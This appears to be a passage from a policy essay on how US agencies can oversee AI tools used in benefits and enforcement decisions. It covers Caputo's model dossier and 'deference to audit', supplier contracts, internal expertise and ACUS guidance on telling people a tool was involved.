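Caputo proposes three changes to US administrative law, rather than having agencies simply buy a second AI system and trust it. The first is a "Model and System Dossier", a file in the administrative record on each AI system that an agency relies on when it makes rules or decides cases. It would set out what the system does, how much discretion people keep and whether they use it, how well the system performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, every change to it, and who is responsible. It would also list the limits the supplier places on access. The amount of detail would depend on the stakes, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more than one that sorts the post.

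An agency that significantly changed its model would have to update the dossier, tell the public and explain the expected effect. To decide whether a change is significant, Caputo would consider whether it alters the share of claims granted, the factors that drive the results or the effects on particular groups, and whether the agency has moved to a different kind of model. The FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini might well have qualified if reviewers were relying on Elsa in their decisions. Routine updates would not qualify, because requiring a public process for each one would freeze the technology.

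As the last change, Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical side of an agency's decisions is reasonable if the agency has completed the required tests and an independent body has verified them. He calls this "deference to audit". Judges can't evaluate an AI model themselves, but they can check whether somebody competent has done so. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed.

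Deference could make shared errors harder to challenge. Suppose an auditor uses a model much like the agency's, and both models tend to overlook letters that appear late in a long file. The audit finds no problem, the court relies on the audit, and the warehouse worker has to prove a flaw that two official bodies missed. Caputo recognises that an agency's own auditors may have the same blind spots as their colleagues, so he wants GAO and inspectors general to check their work. But a separate organisation may still use the same software. For example, the VA's inspectors and the clinicians they inspect both use Copilot Chat.

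It would also be reasonable to require a dossier for the auditor's AI, showing how many of the agency's errors it misses. Claims decided by officers without AI, and then checked by experienced staff, would help to produce that figure. Without it, a court has little basis for deferring to an audit that relied on AI.

Caputo also suggests monitoring the people who review AI recommendations. If an official approves them faster than anyone could read them, or never rejects one, the review is probably a formality. These are useful warning signs, but a low rejection rate may also mean that the tool is good, and a reviewer who knows the rate is being monitored can reject a few recommendations at random. Planting errors among the recommendations is a check that is harder to game.

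In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) compares AI with an expert agency, which knows more than the legislature that created it and may not share the legislature's aims. Legislatures and courts manage this by limiting agencies' tasks, requiring them to give reasons and follow a fixed procedure, and letting the public take part. Caputo would apply similar limits to AI and might leave some questions, such as the military use of autonomous AI, mainly to people. Under such limits, an AI system might propose the threshold at which a company must test a model for danger, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

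The paper is about AI companies and regulators, not benefits offices, and Caputo calls it preliminary. But the limits it proposes would also suit an AI overseer. The system could list refusals that deserve a second look and cite the page of the file behind each concern, which anyone could look up. The claimant could see and respond to the entry for her case, and a person would decide. The requirement to give reasons is the weakest of these protections, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings will eventually allow a better check than anyone can make on a human official.

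Caputo says his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, because his dossier would then be one more layer of paperwork. This is the red-queen problem applied to cost. There is some reason for optimism, because measuring how often an AI overseer errs doesn't take more staff as the number of claims rises, although reading every flagged file does. Preparing 1,000 test files might take one person 20 months, but the agency could reuse them each time a model changes, as long as the law stays the same and the models haven't seen the answers.

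### A choice of suppliers and better contracts

The quality of Caputo's dossier depends on the information the agency can get. He warns that suppliers may resist audits, claim that details are trade secrets, or design their products to make switching suppliers expensive. He proposes contracts that give agencies the right to audit and obtain data, systems that agencies can move to another supplier, and staff who can evaluate what the agency buys. He thinks governments may need to develop their own AI for the most important functions.

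The simplest step is to use a second model from another developer. At 50 cents a file, running one on all 20,000 claims would cost about $10,000 a year, though testing it and training staff would cost more. A second model reduces shared errors a little, as the experiments on model families showed, but it does more to reduce dependence on one supplier. An agency that already knows how to use two models can keep working if one supplier raises its prices, withdraws a product or falls out with the President. In early 2026 HHS staff lost Claude almost overnight but still had ChatGPT and Gemini.

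Tools from different suppliers may run on the same model. Deloitte built Elsa around Claude, for instance, and another contractor could sell an agency a different tool that also uses Claude. If the agency bought both, the second tool would repeat the first one's mistakes. The contracts therefore have to name the underlying model, and the agency has to test whether the second model catches errors that the first one makes.

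An agency can avoid much of this dependence by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. The agency then controls when the model changes and doesn't have to send medical files to a company. But it has to pay for hardware and for people to keep the system secure. The model may also be less accurate than a commercial one, in which case more claimants would get wrong decisions. An audit office has a better case than a benefits office for accepting lower accuracy in exchange for independence, because its model only picks out files for people to read.

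Most of the benefit to an overseer comes from controlling a model, which doesn't require building one. Developing a new model with public money would cost far more, and the bodies described in the previous section can barely afford to test the existing ones.

Most agencies will go on using commercial products, so their contracts matter more. Four terms would deal with problems that have already come up.

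| Term | What the contract would require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The agency can export all prompts and answers | Seattle requires this of the generative AI tools it approves |
| Testing | The agency and its auditors can test the system and publish the results | The Dutch identity-data office didn't know which features its passport-photo algorithm used |
| Model changes | The supplier gives notice and offers both versions for a few weeks | Elsa had both Claude and Gemini for a time in March 2026 |
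| Exit | The supplier hands over data, prompts and logs, and keeps the old model available while people can still appeal | An expert who reruns a claimant's prompt needs the original model |

Federal rules on buying AI cover part of this. OMB issued a memorandum on the subject in 2024, and The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* notes that OMB issued new guidance in April 2025. In the 2025 purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, OMB told agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier, for example by seeking data and models that they can move elsewhere. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find out what output the previous model gave an officer about a particular claim.

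A small agency may not be able to get these terms. A city with a few hundred chatbot users is a tiny customer for Microsoft or Google and will usually have to accept the standard contract. Agencies can improve their position by buying together, and a national government could refuse to approve any product for use on individual cases unless the supplier accepted the same basic terms everywhere. Such a rule could leave agencies with fewer products to choose from, at least at first. Suppliers could most reasonably resist the demand to keep old models running, since it ties up computers for a handful of appeals. A time limit would reduce the cost, and so would saving the original outputs, which would make most reruns unnecessary.

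Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding information. Caputo points out that a US court can order a company to show confidential material to the judge and the other side's experts without making it public. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't be making decisions about people's rights.

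Prospective benchmarking could strengthen these contracts. Engstrom and Ho suggest using the held-out cases to set a performance standard that a contractor's system must meet, even if the agency can't inspect how the system works. A contract could let the agency leave without penalty if AI-aided decisions were clearly worse than unaided ones. The parties would have to agree on the sample size in advance, because with 400 held-out claims a supplier could blame a two-point gap on chance.

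These terms do not apply when an officer uses a personal chatbot account, and a right to test is useless if nobody in the agency can design a test.

### Expertise inside agencies

Sharkey (2025) argues in *Regulatory insights from governmental uses of AI* that agencies can learn to regulate AI by using it. Federal agencies already study, buy, use and develop AI, so they have had to answer many of the questions they face as regulators. An agency that has struggled to get information from a supplier has some idea how little other customers can find out. Experience may also help regulators judge when they know enough to act and when they are waiting too long. Sharkey adds that companies may trust rules more when the agency that writes them uses AI itself, and that good practice in government can spread to private firms.

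Regulators who have never used these tools would probably write worse rules for them, but everyday use teaches people mostly about errors they can see, such as Elsa's invented guidance documents, and much less about omissions. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one even after 45 questions. Agencies also come to depend on the products they learn from.

Sharkey's argument is therefore strongest for agencies that test their tools as well as use them. If the FDA tested Elsa on finished reviews, it would learn how to run such a test and where its results can mislead, which would help it judge companies' evidence about their own AI. It would learn much less from a year of only prompting Elsa.

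#### Internal control or the courts

*The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) also puts the emphasis inside agencies, but for a different reason. It argues that courts are badly placed to control government algorithms. A court hears a case only if somebody knows enough to bring one, and many people never learn that an algorithm was involved. Courts also see only one kind of error, because people sue over benefits they were refused, not benefits they got by mistake. A single wrong decision may reveal little about the system that produced it. When courts do find a problem, they tend to order more procedure, which adds to the workload of the staff who made the mistake.

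Haim argues that an agency can do better because it can watch how its officers use a tool and keep adjusting it. Haim draws several principles from US guidance and research. Agencies should keep evaluating a tool after they introduce it, write down who is responsible for what, and mix technical staff with people who know the work. They should also decide which kinds of error matter most, and have different people build and evaluate a system. The last principle requires few resources and matters a great deal, because people rarely look hard for faults in their own project.

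Haim acknowledges several ways internal control fails. US immigration officers pressured their agency over a tool that assessed whether to detain people during deportation proceedings, and the agency adjusted the tool to fit the officers' preference for detention. When staff who take calls about suspected child abuse wrongly dismiss one, the case may end up in the newspapers, but hardly anyone hears about it when they send investigators to an innocent family. They are therefore more likely to overrule an algorithm when it rates a child's risk as low than when it rates it as high, so the algorithm loses much of its value as a check on unnecessary investigations. Agencies also tend to cut quality reviews when backlogs grow.

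Even a sensible measure, such as how often officers disagree with their agency's tool, can improve without better decisions. An agency that wants fewer disagreements can pressure the officers to agree with the tool or retrain the tool to copy them.

The NEH case is difficult for Haim's position. The agency had a careful internal process for awarding grants, but outside officials bypassed it. A court could not have written a better prompt, but it could order the government to hand over the one Fox used. Internal control also failed at VA, but there an inspector general found the problem without a patient having to sue. Haim does leave a role for outside law, including rules requiring agencies to disclose which algorithms they use and how they test them, and lawsuits that seek to reform a whole system. The NEH case is a reason to add a power to obtain records when an agency's leaders are the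 problem.

Expertise is also expensive. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, a team of three would cost about $1 million, or roughly $50 for each of the 20,000 claims. That is a lot for one agency, but agencies with similar work could share an oversight board, as Engstrom and Ho suggest. They name Social Security, the immigration courts, and the bodies that hear Medicare and veterans' appeals. The board could include outside academics and groups representing the people affected. But it would take up the time of scarce AI specialists, and Engstrom and Ho warn that it might know too little about how the tools perform day to day. Results from held-out cases would give the board concrete evidence to discuss.

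#### Telling people that a tool was involved

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has produced the most practical advice on what agencies should tell the people affected. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) covers tools that help agencies find and pursue people or companies that may have broken the rules. It recommends that agencies assess the risks, train anyone who relies on the output, list the tools on their websites and give people a way to complain. It also recommends that, when an agency notifies someone of an action such as an audit, the agency say whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for it.

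This is a lower bar than the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. A summary an officer reads before deciding could easily be a meaningful basis for the decision, even if the agency insists that the file was the principal one. If the warehouse worker's refusal letter said so, she would know to ask for the summary while it still existed, and adding that sentence would cost the agency almost nothing. The recommendation doesn't cover her claim, though, because refusing a benefit isn't enforcement. The recommendation is also only advice, so an agency can ignore it.

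Enforcement agencies have good reason to keep some details of their AI tools secret, because disclosure can help people avoid detection. A tax cheat who learns which figures trigger an audit, for example, will change those figures. This reason doesn't apply to the bare fact that a tool played a part in a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, the report behind the recommendation, Karanicolas (2024) advises agencies to withhold information only where disclosure would clearly harm the administration of justice and the harm would outweigh the public interest.

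Karanicolas was more demanding than ACUS in some respects. Karanicolas considered a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review isn't always meaningful, and criticized agencies' lack of clear standards for words such as "fair", "safe" and "explainable". Karanicolas also wanted agencies to audit AI systems after a trial, admit failures and plan for retiring systems that don't work. ACUS asked for oversight and corrective action but did not include an explicit step for retiring a tool. Such a step would be useful because an agency that has cut staff in anticipation of savings from an AI tool will find it hard to switch the tool off.

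None of the four recommendations in ACUS's later *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) has AI in its title. One is about obtaining government records for use in agency proceedings, which is what a claimant is trying to do when she asks for the chatbot's summary of her file.
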